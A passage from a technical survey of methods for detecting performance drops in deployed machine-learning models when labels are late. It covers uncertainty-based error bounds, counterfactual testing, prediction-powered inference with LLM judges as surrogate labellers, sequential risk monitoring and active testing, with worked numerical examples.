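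Suppose that 10% of reference predictions are wrong. The monitor flags 8% of all cases, made up of 6% that are wrong and 2% that are right. If it later flags 15%, the bound is 15% − 2% = 13%. This is above the reference 10%, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough data.

The assumption fails if the new cases look difficult but aren't. If the share of cases that are flagged but predicted correctly rises from 2% to 8%, the monitor flags 14% and calculates a bound of 12%. It eventually raises an alarm even though the error rate is still 10%.

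A concept shift can cause the opposite failure. If mistakes outside the flagged group rise from 4% to 9% of all cases while the inputs stay the same, the error rate rises to 15% but the monitor raises no alarm. The assumption still holds, because the number of cases that are flagged but predicted correctly has not risen. It guarantees that alarms are trustworthy, but not that the monitor detects failures.

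Amoukou and colleagues also offer a more sensitive test, which compares the bound with the reference share of cases that are flagged and wrong, 6% in the example. If the monitor flags 11%, the bound of 9% is too low for an alarm on the original test but can trigger one on this test. However, the more sensitive test can also raise an alarm when the overall error rate has not changed, for example if flagged mistakes rise from 6% to 9% while other mistakes fall from 4% to 1%.

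The researchers used the more sensitive test in their main experiments. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, it had 83% power, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied to predicted errors, had 67% power, and 41% of its alarms were false. However, their test looks for a rise in average error, while the new test counts large errors, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at detecting a rise in average error. With true errors available, the test of average error classified 57 of 2,129 shifts in one dataset as harmful, while the new test classified 961 as harmful.

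A more realistic experiment used US census data. The researchers trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to data up to 2018. The new test detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift. About 2% of its alarms were false, so an operator could take an alarm seriously.

#### Using the model's own uncertainty

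*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) replaces the second model with the deployed model's uncertainty, measured as 1 − confidence. The paper studies models that keep adjusting themselves to new, unlabelled inputs. This can keep a model accurate for longer, but it can also ruin the model, in the worst case leaving it predicting the same class for every input.

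Schirmer and colleagues' bound has a similar form to Amoukou and colleagues' but relies on a weaker assumption. Suppose flagged cases rise from 8% to 16% of all cases, and three-quarters of them are still wrong. Cases that are flagged but right then rise from 2% to 4%, which breaks Amoukou and colleagues' assumption. Schirmer and colleagues allow this increase as long as it is no larger than the share of cases that are wrong but not flagged. Here the increase is 2 percentage points and that share is about 3.7%, so their bound remains valid.

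Adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, so the method sets a new threshold for flagging after each update, using the same 1,000 labelled reference cases.

The researchers allowed a rise in error of five percentage points and a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. When they added strong noise to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for all four adaptation methods tested. It raised no alarm on unaltered photographs or on satellite images where the error rate rose slowly but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed to predicting a single class.

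Uncertainty did not work for two adaptation methods that update only the last layer. These methods made the uncertainty scores of right and wrong predictions too similar to tell apart, and the monitor missed severe shifts. Measuring each input's distance from the nearest class in the model's internal representation gave a better bound.

Schirmer and colleagues used true labels to check the assumptions in their experiments. Their own held in nearly all cases after a short initial period. The one lasting exception was a model that did not adapt and faced the strongest noise, which matters because the model usually stays fixed in ordinary monitoring. Amoukou and colleagues' assumption failed for the error rate when noise gradually worsened, so their false-alarm guarantee no longer applied. They had found only small violations in their own data, which suggests that an operator can't count on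 results from one setting holding in another.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

The methods described so far treat a change in the recorded inputs as a change in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also allows for faults in the software that prepares the data, like the corrupted page-visit records in the previous section. Suppose a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening drops. If subscribers are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But if the software has failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

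Two existing methods each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the later ones, which is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport pairs each later case with reference cases and borrows their labels, which is right if only the recording has changed. *Explanatory Model Monitoring* uses this second approach. Leest and colleagues compared their errors in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1:

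| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

With the wrong cause, each method was worse than assuming that nothing had happened. When both causes were present, both methods were worse.

Their solution is to reproduce each change separately on the reference data:

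1. Use technical records to find faults in the data, such as failed matches, outdated values or a new software version.
2. Introduce the same faults into the labelled reference cases. If matching now fails for 25% of users, remove the affected features from a random 25% of reference cases and fill the gaps as the deployed software does.
3. Weight the reference cases so that features unaffected by the faults have the same distribution as in the later data.
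4. Run the model on these altered cases and compare its predictions with their known labels.

The result is an estimate of current performance. Rerunning the test without one fault estimates how much fixing that fault would help. In one week of a simulated deployment, matching failed for many users, but fixing it would hardly have improved the model. Correcting a much less obvious error in payment types would have helped more.

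The method assumes that the operator has found the faults and can reproduce them. It also assumes that, among cases with the same unaffected features, the other features and the outcome are distributed as before. For instance, if listening data are outdated and the operator weights only by age and country, the test can't reproduce a drop in listening among people of the same age and country.

Leest and colleagues evaluated the method on real datasets with simulated faults. For subscribers with missing data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. Assuming no change did better for the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.4 for the new method. In the main experiments, the method was given the exact faults present, which an operator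 will rarely know. In a separate experiment with four simultaneous faults, its estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified.

The method also failed clearly in the simulated deployment, missing a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8. The drop came from the original data, not from a simulated fault, and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. The researchers couldn't establish the cause. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator who relied on the estimate would have learned of the problem more than a month later.

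### Which errors the guarantees rule out

The confidence methods, SEES and counterfactual testing estimate performance but don't limit how often an alarm based on the estimate would be wrong. The other methods do:

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Limit on missed failures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised D3M | Yes, for each batch | Yes, if disagreement rises enough | P(Y given X) is unchanged, and disagreement reflects harm |
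| Amoukou and colleagues | Yes, at all times | No | Cases that are flagged but right have not become more common |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Yes, at all times | No | Any increase in such cases is no larger than the share of unflagged mistakes |

D3M's limit applies to each batch separately, so false alarms accumulate if the operator runs it every day.

Unlabelled data can't confirm any of these assumptions, because a pure concept shift can break them without changing the inputs. Schirmer and colleagues state that checking theirs requires labels, and they leave finding warning signs to future work.

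Unlabelled data can sometimes show that an assumption is wrong. If no weighting of a few features makes the reference inputs resemble the later ones, the shift isn't a sparse joint shift. If the later data contain kinds of input that the reference data lack, no weighting of the reference data can represent them. The operator can also check some conditions using only the reference data, such as whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, or whether the features distinguish the classes well enough for SEES.

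An operator whose labels are late can check old estimates against the labels when they arrive. In the running example, the operator would learn after 60 days whether the method had been right about a particular shift. A good record is useful evidence if later shifts have similar causes, but a lender's estimates could be accurate through years of gradual change and still be wrong when a recession starts.

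## Combining a few labels with many unlabelled inputs

The accuracy of an estimate made without labels depends on its assumption about the shift. With even a few current labels, the operator can measure the estimate's error and correct for bias, while still using the many unlabelled cases to make the estimate precise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach prediction-powered inference in 2023, but *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that it closely resembles classical methods from survey statistics.

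### How labels correct a surrogate

A surrogate label is another model's output used in place of the true label. For example, a large language model (LLM) can judge whether a chatbot's answer is correct, or a slow, accurate image classifier can check a fast one. The surrogate loss is 1 if the deployed model's prediction disagrees with the surrogate label and 0 if it agrees.

Suppose the operator in the running example collects 200 labelled and 9,800 unlabelled cases over ten days. A judge marks 17% of the unlabelled predictions as wrong. Among the labelled cases it marks 15% as wrong, but the true labels show that only 13% are. The judge therefore overstates the error rate by two points, and the corrected estimate is

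17% + (13% − 15%) = 15%

The labels alone would have given an estimate of 13%. But the judge marked fewer predictions as wrong in the labelled sample than among the unlabelled inputs, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to contain easier cases. The corrected estimate allows for this.

The general formula gives the surrogate a weight λ:

estimate = λ · (average surrogate loss on unlabelled cases) + average of (true loss − λ · surrogate loss) on labelled cases

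The example uses λ = 1, and setting λ = 0 removes the surrogate from the estimate. If the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases, the two surrogate terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however bad the surrogate is.

It also stays unbiased under pure concept shift. The judge marks as many predictions wrong as before, but the labelled cases contain more mistakes, which raises the estimate.

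### How many labels this saves

Let n be the number of labelled cases, N the number of unlabelled ones, and ρ the correlation between true and surrogate loss. Let σ and τ be the standard deviations of the true and surrogate losses. The labelled and unlabelled cases are independent, so their variances add:

variance = λ²τ²/N + (σ² + λ²τ² − 2λρστ)/n

This is smallest when

λ = (ρσ/τ) · N/(n + N)

Substituting this value gives

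variance = (σ²/n) · [1 − ρ²N/(n + N)]

The labels alone would give a variance of σ²/n, so the factor in square brackets is the share of labels the operator still needs. When unlabelled cases greatly outnumber labelled ones, the share saved is about ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed.

In the running example, 20 of each day's 1,000 cases have labels, so N/(n + N) is 0.98. The table shows how many labels the operator needs to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% with 80% power, if the correlation stays the same.

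| Correlation between true and surrogate loss | Share of labels still needed | Labels needed | Days of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 253 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 231 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 191 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 37% | 94 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 21% | 52 | 3 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a surrogate only moderately correlated with the labels saves few of them. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) use the same formula to compare machine translation systems. They point out that the sign of the correlation makes no difference. An automatic score that tends to fall when human scores rise still saves labels, because its weight is negative.

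The deployed model's own confidence can serve as a surrogate. The earlier model is 95% confident on 80% of cases and between 50% and 90% confident on the rest. If it is calibrated, its uncertainty (1 − confidence) has a correlation of only 0.375 with its mistakes, so using it as a surrogate would reduce the 253 labels to about 218.

#### Choosing the weight from few labels

The best weight depends on the correlation, which the operator has to estimate from labelled cases. At a 10% error rate, a day's 20 labelled cases include about two mistakes, so they provide very little information about how well the judge identifies mistakes.

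*No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates how this uncertainty affects the estimate when losses are normally distributed. If the surrogate is uncorrelated with the true loss, estimating the weight always makes the result noisier than using labels alone. If they are correlated, the surrogate reduces noise only once there are enough labels. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) finds that the problem is worse when surrogate scores vary little from case to case, and recommends ridge regression, which makes the estimated weight less sensitive to chance.

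Small samples also make the normal approximation unreliable. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that avoids the approximation, but the test assumes that scores are distributed symmetrically around their average. That assumption may be reasonable for the difference between two translation systems, but it would not suit the running example, where 90% of losses are 0 and 10% are 1.

### LLM judges as surrogate labellers

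An LLM judge can cheaply assess thousands of answers a day. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat these verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, although the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers can affect a judge's verdicts.

How often a judge agrees with the true verdict is a poor guide to how many labels it saves, though people often use it to describe a judge's quality. At an error rate of 10%, a judge that approves every prediction agrees with the truth on 90% of cases but saves no labels. A judge that flags 60% of the model's mistakes and 6% of its correct predictions agrees on 90.6% of cases, only slightly more, but its correlation with the true loss is about 0.51.

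*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that high agreement doesn't guarantee low bias either. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still misstate the error rate by five points in either direction. An operator who relied on such a judge without any true labels could miss a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, or see that rise when the rate had stayed at 10%.

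Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of true labels the operator needs by more than half.

For example, suppose that in a yes-or-no task the judge and the deployed model are each wrong on 10% of cases, and never on the same ones. The judge disagrees with the model whenever either is wrong, so it flags all the model's mistakes and an equal number of correct predictions. ρ² is then 0.44, and the number of labels needed falls from 253 to about 143.

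The saving shrinks further if the judge and the model share mistakes, which could well happen if they were trained on similar data. If the judge makes the same mistake on half the cases the model gets wrong, it marks those predictions as correct. With the judge's overall error rate still at 10%, ρ² then falls to about 0.20, and the operator needs about 204 labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They saved more than half of the labels only when a state-of-the-art model judged a much weaker one. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to evaluating the newest models, but a smaller one for a company that monitors a small, cheap model and can afford to have a much stronger model judge a sample of its answers.

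The judge's instructions can also change its bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a judge whose prompt included example verdicts. An unbalanced mix of "accept" and "reject" examples could inflate the reported accuracy but did not lower it. The experiments used only one answering model and one judge, so other judges may behave differently. The paper recommends balancing the examples and comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on each new kind of data.

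An operator who edits the judge's prompt could mistake the effect of the edit for a change in the deployed model. To prevent this, the operator can run the edited judge on the labelled cases again, so that the correction accounts for its bias.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

A one-off estimate isn't enough for a monitor that the operator checks continually. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* therefore adds surrogate labels to Podkopaev and Ramdas's anytime-valid test of the running risk. The method, PPRM, works as follows:

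1. At each step, collect a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones, and get surrogate labels for all of them.
2. Estimate the current risk with the weighted formula above. Choose the weight from earlier steps, for example the previous 60.
3. Average the estimates from all steps so far, and use the result in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in place of the average true loss.

The weight must not depend on the current step's data, because that could bias the estimate. The test then keeps its limit on false alarms, even if the surrogate is poor.

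The guarantee, which the paper calls assumption-free, makes no assumptions about the surrogate or the type of shift, but it needs the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step to be independent draws from the same distribution. If a lender has labels only for approved loans, it measures the surrogate's bias on approved applicants and may wrongly apply that estimate to all applicants.

#### Detection times

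In the main experiments, each step provided one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The researchers allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would consider high.

In an experiment on images with gradually increasing noise, a much deeper image classifier supplied the surrogate labels. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, while monitoring with labels alone raised one at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which uses no new labels, raised no alarm.

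In the other main experiment, a small LLM answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk crossed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and monitoring with labels alone did so at about step 530. PPRM shortened the delay between the crossing and the alarm by about 20% on images and 12% on LLM answers.

A better judge made more difference. The table shows the average step at which PPRM raised an alarm on the LLM task, with judges ordered from weakest to strongest.

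| Judge | Alarm with the weight fixed at 1 | Alarm with an adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1 and an adaptive weight, PPRM raised the alarm 170 steps after the risk crossed the limit, compared with 250 steps for labels alone. With the weakest judge and a fixed weight, it was hardly faster than labels alone. In the image experiments, an inaccurate surrogate with a fixed weight could make PPRM slower than labels alone, while an adaptive weight made it about as fast.

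The choice of hard questions may have affected these results. The researchers selected questions that another Qwen model had answered incorrectly, so the Qwen judges may have been unusually unreliable on them.

The deployed model can also act as its own surrogate. An ordinary error rate would not work here, because a model always agrees with its own prediction and the surrogate loss would always be 0. The researchers instead used a squared loss, which compares the model's predicted probabilities with the label and is larger when the model is uncertain. On the images, this made the alarm go off earlier, at about step 760 instead of about 790.

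#### Why the gain is smaller than the formula suggests

The variance formula overstates the benefit because an anytime-valid margin also depends on the range of possible values. An ordinary loss lies between 0 and 1, but with one label per step, PPRM's estimate can lie between −λ and 1 + λ, so the margin has to allow for a wider range.

We can apply the paper's approximate formula for detection time to the running example. Suppose the error rate is 15% from the start, the alarm threshold is 12% and the lower bound has an error rate of 2.5%. With ρ and λ both 0.5 and 49 unlabelled cases per label, PPRM needs about 1,100 labels to detect the problem, while using labels alone takes about 1,210. The saving is about 8%, compared with the 24% implied by the variance formula.

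The wider range matters most when the failure is severe. If the error rate were 50%, the same calculation would give about 32 labels for PPRM and 25 for a method that uses labels alone. The approximation is rough for such small numbers, but it suggests that a surrogate is more useful for detecting a modest decline than a sudden collapse.

### A kernel test with unlabelled data

PPRM tests only the average loss. Lee and colleagues use the same idea to compare whole distributions with a kernel test. In their setting, the response is hard to observe, but the covariates are available for every case. The null hypothesis is that the response has the same distribution in both samples, whether or not the covariates do.

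If the operator chooses the true label as the response and the input as the covariate, this method tests for a change in P(Y), not in the joint distribution. In the lending example, half the loans still default after the reversal, so the test would not detect it. If the operator chose the model's loss as the response, the test would easily detect the same reversal. In principle, an operator could also use the whole pair (x, y) as the response, but the experiments do not include this case.

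The test has four steps:

1. Split the labelled data in two. Use one part to build a function f that gives high values to responses typical of one sample and low values to those typical of the other.
2. Apply f to the responses in the other part, which reduces each to a single number.
3. Train a regression model to predict this number from the covariates, and apply it to the unlabelled cases too.
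4. Combine the predictions with the real values to estimate the average of f in each sample, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors.

In step 3, the regression model must not make predictions for cases it was trained on. The researchers therefore split the cases in half, train one model on each half, and use each model to make predictions for the other half.

For a 5% false-alarm rate and large samples, the power is approximately

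Φ(−1.645 + (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(v₁ + v₂))

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true averages of f in the two samples, and v₁ and v₂ are the variances of their estimates. Unlabelled data leave the difference between the averages unchanged and reduce the variances, so they increase the power.

If f is the loss and the reference sample is very large, the formula also applies to the running example. After five days, the operator has 100 labelled and 4,900 unlabelled cases. Labels alone give about 40% power to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. Adding the predictions increases power to 49% if their correlation with the true loss is 0.5, and to 74% if it is 0.8.

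Lee and colleagues tried the method on written descriptions of birds, grouped by diet or habitat. They used the descriptions as responses and photographs of the birds as covariates. The table shows each test's power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Groups compared | Permutation kernel test, descriptions only | Split-sample kernel test, descriptions only | Split-sample kernel test with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
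| Insect and forest | 96% | 84% | 99% |
| Fish and wetland | 63% | 47% | 81% |
| Seed and scrub | 99% | 92% | 99.8% |

Splitting the sample reduces power, but here using the photographs more than offset the loss. The photographs are closely related to the descriptions, and the gains were smaller in simulations where the covariates were weakly related to the response.

The method's false-alarm guarantee holds only as the samples grow and the regression model becomes accurate. A permutation test would avoid this limitation, but it isn't valid here because the covariates can differ between the samples even when the response does not. The method is also designed for samples of a fixed size, not for the repeated checks used in monitoring.

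### Betting on predictions

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, offer an anytime-valid alternative. Like the betting test of the error rate, it multiplies an imaginary gambler's wealth at each step, but the bet is on predictions for unlabelled cases. Each step works as follows:

1. Train a small model on the new labelled batch, and use it to predict the outcome of each new unlabelled case.
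2. Turn the predictions into a positive score K, which is higher when more of the predicted outcomes are positive.
3. Generate M artificial datasets from the reference distribution, each with as many labelled and unlabelled cases as the real one. Repeat the first two steps on each.
4. Multiply the wealth by

e = (M + 1) · K₀ / (K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M)

where K₀ is the score of the real data and the others are the scores of the artificial datasets.

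For example, if the real score is 12 and three artificial scores are 10, 9 and 9, e is 4 × 12/40 = 1.2. If nothing has changed, the real dataset is just like the artificial ones, and any of the scores could have been K₀. The values of e for all M + 1 choices add up to M + 1, so their average is 1 and the gambler can't expect to profit. As in the earlier betting test, the operator can raise an alarm when the gambler's wealth reaches 20.

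This holds however inaccurate the small model is, but the null hypothesis is that neither the labelled nor the unlabelled data have changed. An operator has to assume label shift to interpret an alarm as a change in P(Y), or assume that P(X) has not changed to interpret it as a change in P(Y | X).

#### What the label shift assumption adds

When an LLM judges a model's answers, Y can be whether an answer is wrong, and X the judge's verdict. The label shift assumption then means that neither the share of wrong answers the judge flags nor the share of correct answers it flags has changed.

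If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the judge that flags 60% of mistakes and 6% of correct predictions will flag 14.1% of all predictions instead of 11.4%. Under the assumption, a simple test of that share would detect the change with about 910 verdicts, which the operator has on the first day. Prediction-powered inference with the same judge would still require about 190 labels, or more than nine days of labelling.

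But the share of flagged predictions would also rise to 14.1% if the error rate stayed at 10% and the judge began flagging 9% of correct predictions instead of 6%. This could happen if users started asking about topics on which the judge is less accurate. A test that assumes label shift could then raise a false alarm, whereas prediction-powered inference would use new labels to correct for the judge's larger bias.

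When P(X) is fixed, the unlabelled inputs provide no evidence of a change, for the same reason as in the earlier likelihood-ratio calculation, so any advantage the method has over other tests must come from how it uses the labelled cases.

#### Simulations and experiments

Tenzer and colleagues simulated a rise in the share of positive outcomes from 50% to 52%. Each step provided 15 labelled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones. The correlation between X and Y was either 0.3 or 0.7. They ran each test 500 times, and each run had 500 steps with 128 artificial datasets per step.

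Under label shift, the method helped most when the correlation was low and there were only 30 unlabelled cases, where it had more power than the best competing test for most of the run. When the correlation was high and there were 135 unlabelled cases, a test of X alone had the most power. When P(X) was fixed, the method had more power than the other tests at both correlations, including a test based on prediction-powered inference.

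The best test varies, so the researchers also combine several tests, dividing the gambler's wealth among them at each step based on past results. The combination keeps the false-alarm guarantee, and the operator doesn't have to choose a test in advance.

They then used an LLM judge to test whether one model was better at maths than another. Each step had 10 labelled answers and either 10 or 60 unlabelled ones. With 10 unlabelled answers, every test had low power, but adding the new method to the combination helped. With 60, the benefit was smaller. The experiment compared two models on the same kind of questions, so it doesn't show how stable a judge would be when the questions change.

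In practice, the operator knows the reference distribution only from a sample, so the artificial datasets are slightly wrong. The false-alarm rate can then exceed its limit by up to the distance between the estimated and true distributions of all the data so far. This distance can grow as monitoring continues, so a long-running monitor needs a large reference sample.

### Why late labels still delay the alarm

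The experiments on these methods do not test long label delays, but the assumptions behind prediction-powered inference imply that it helps little with them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* states that the labels must come from a representative sample of the population under study. If that population is today's cases, the operator needs labels for a sample of those cases to measure the surrogate's current bias, and in the running example those labels arrive in 60 days.

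The expected wait for an alarm is therefore still the label delay plus the days of labelling. With labels alone, the alarm comes around day 73, after the model has made about 3,650 extra mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes around day 70, after about 3,500 extra mistakes, and with a correlation of 0.8, around day 65, after about 3,250.

An operator could instead apply an old correction to today's surrogate labels. This gives an estimate the same day but assumes that the surrogate's bias has not changed. Suppose the judge flagged 11.4% of predictions when the true error rate was 10%, so the correction is −1.4 points. If a pure concept shift raises the error rate to 15%, the judge still flags 11.4%, and the estimate stays at 10% until new labels arrive.

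One version of PPRM handles labels that arrive only at some steps. In the image experiments, it still detected shift faster than a method using labels alone. Between labels, it relies on Schirmer and colleagues' bound, and therefore on their assumption about how uncertainty relates to mistakes. This version helps when some steps have no labels, but any labels that arrive must still be for inputs from the current step.

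If labels are late because of a backlog, a surrogate could shorten the delay by reducing the number of cases sent for labelling. With a correlation of 0.8, the operator could get the same precision from about eight labels a day as from 20 without a surrogate.

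## Deciding which cases to label and when

So far, the operator in the running example has picked each day's 20 cases for labelling at random. The operator could instead choose cases that look more informative, such as those where the model is uncertain or the input is unusual, or save some labels for days when something seems to have changed. Either choice can speed up detection, but can also delay it if the change isn't the kind the operator expected.

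### Labelling uncertain cases more often

The earlier model is 95% confident on 800 of each day's 1,000 cases and less confident on the other 200. It is wrong on 5% of the confident cases and 30% of the uncertain ones. If an operator samples cases in proportion to the model's uncertainty, they label 1% of the confident cases and 6% of the uncertain ones, or 8 and 12 a day. These 20 cases contain four mistakes on average, so the sample's error rate averages 20%, while the true rate is 10%.

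To correct this, the operator divides the loss on each labelled case by the probability of labelling it. Each confident case then stands for 100 cases and each uncertain one for about 17, so the estimate averages

(0.4 × 100 + 3.6 × 16.7) / 1,000 = 10%

The general formula is

estimate = (1/N) · Σ Lᵢ / πᵢ

where N is the number of predictions, the sum covers the labelled cases, Lᵢ is the loss and πᵢ is the probability of labelling case i. A case enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then counts 1/πᵢ times, so on average it contributes exactly its own loss. This holds after any kind of shift, even if the model's uncertainty is misleading. But the operator must know the probabilities, and none of them can be zero. Labels that go missing through the model's own decisions often break both conditions.

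Unequal weights make an estimate noisier. If the loss has the same variance σ² for every case, a weighted average has variance σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², where wᵢ = 1/πᵢ. The labels are therefore worth as much as

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

random labels. For the 8 confident and 12 uncertain cases, this is 1,000² / (8 × 100² + 12 × 16.7²), or 12.

This formula leaves out the benefit of targeting, which is that the operator gets more labels where the loss varies most. If the operator labels a fixed number of cases from each group, the variance of the weighted estimate is

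0.8² · p(1 − p)/n + 0.2² · r(1 − r)/m

where p and r are the error rates on confident and uncertain cases, and n and m are the numbers of labels. Comparing this with the variance of a simple random sample shows how many random labels each split is really worth. The table also covers a pure concept shift that raises the error rate on confident cases from 5% to 11.25%, and so the overall rate to 15%.

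| Confident cases labelled per day | Uncertain cases labelled per day | Worth in random labels before the shift | Worth after the shift | Days of labelling to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 12 |
| 13 | 7 | 25.4 | 20.8 | 11 |
| 8 | 12 | 20.0 | 14.7 | 15 |
| 2 | 18 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 52 |

A simple random sample takes 13 days to detect this shift with 80% power. Moderate targeting, which labels 13 confident and 7 uncertain cases a day, reduces this to 11 days. Heavy targeting, which labels 2 confident and 18 uncertain cases a day, increases it to 52 days, because two labels a day have to represent 800 confident cases.

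The model's uncertainty reflects where it used to make mistakes. Heavily targeting uncertain cases therefore works worst when the model starts to fail on cases where it is confident, which is when the operator most needs it to work, because those cases have the fewest labels and the largest weights.

Choosing unusual inputs to label has a similar trade-off. Suppose 1% of cases are of a new kind, such as scans from a new machine. A random sample of 20 cases a day would include one about every five days. An operator who looks for them could label five a day and soon find out whether the model can handle them, but those labels wouldn't show how the model performs on the other 99% of cases.

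### Active testing

Research on active testing studies how to choose labels to measure a model's performance. The operator has a fixed pool of N unlabelled cases and picks M of them one at a time, using earlier labels to decide which to pick next. Because each pick changes the pool, the simple weights above no longer apply. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) gives the weights that do, in a method called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). The case in position m gets the weight

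v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1]

where q is the probability of picking it from the cases still in the pool. The average of v times the loss is an unbiased estimate of the pool's risk. If every remaining case is equally likely, all the weights are 1. If the operator picks the first of 20 cases from a pool of 1,000 with twice the uniform probability, its weight is about 0.51.

*Active Testing* (2021) shows that if the operator already knew every loss and picked cases in proportion to it, a single label would give the exact error rate. In practice, a surrogate model has to estimate the losses. When the loss is 0 or 1, the usual rule picks cases in proportion to the square root of the estimated probability that the deployed model is wrong, which gives a split close to the 13 and 7 above.

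Rules for choosing which cases to label for training don't necessarily suit testing. Active learning, which picks cases to label in order to improve a model, often avoids those whose outcome is unpredictable, because more training wouldn't help with them. The model still makes mistakes on those cases, so a test has to include them. In one of the *Active Testing* experiments, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty worked better than a rule borrowed from active learning.

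LURE and random sampling are both unbiased, so LURE can only do better by lowering variance, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes. A poor surrogate can increase the variance instead. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) warns that bad weights from early picks can stay in the average even after the surrogate improves.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found this problem on two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*. Over 1,000 repetitions with up to 500 labels, random sampling estimated the model's loss more accurately than LURE. They think the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly.

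Their own method, PPAT, combines LURE with surrogate losses from a strong off-the-shelf model. It replaces each true loss with

true loss − λ · (surrogate loss − average surrogate loss in the pool)

and then applies the LURE weights. As in prediction-powered inference, the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. PPAT also picks different cases, preferring those where this adjusted loss is likely to be far from zero. PPAT was more accurate than random sampling and LURE on four tables of data and both image collections, except that one version only matched random sampling on Tiny-ImageNet. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also compared it with random labels combined with the same surrogate, and PPAT still did better. But they tested it on fixed pools, so the results don't show how quickly it would detect a change.

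### Active prediction-powered inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, add targeted labels to prediction-powered inference. For the error rate, their estimate is the average over all cases of

surrogate loss + (true loss − surrogate loss) · ξ/π

where ξ is 1 if the operator labels the case and 0 otherwise. With the same π for every case, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1. The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the true and surrogate losses. The operator should therefore label cases where the surrogate is likely to be wrong about whether the model made a mistake. Cases where the model is likely to be wrong don't need as many labels if the surrogate reliably identifies them.

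The LLM judge that flags 60% of mistakes and 6% of correct predictions would flag 114 of 1,000 predictions. Its verdict is wrong for about 47% of those and about 4.5% of the other 886. The best split of 20 labels is about 6 flagged and 14 unflagged cases, whereas a random sample would contain about 2 and 18. With ordinary prediction-powered inference, 20 randomly chosen labels are worth about 27 without a judge. With the better split, they are worth about 30. Most of the benefit here comes from having the judge's verdict on every case, and targeting adds only a little.

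Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that classical inference needs. This is a best case, and it includes the saving from using predictions at all. In two-class problems, their practical rule samples in proportion to uncertainty, which gives the split of 8 and 12 above, rather than in proportion to its square root. But they also mix the rule with uniform sampling in case the model is wrongly confident. An equal mix changes the split to 12 and 8, which is worth about 25 random labels, almost as many as the best split.

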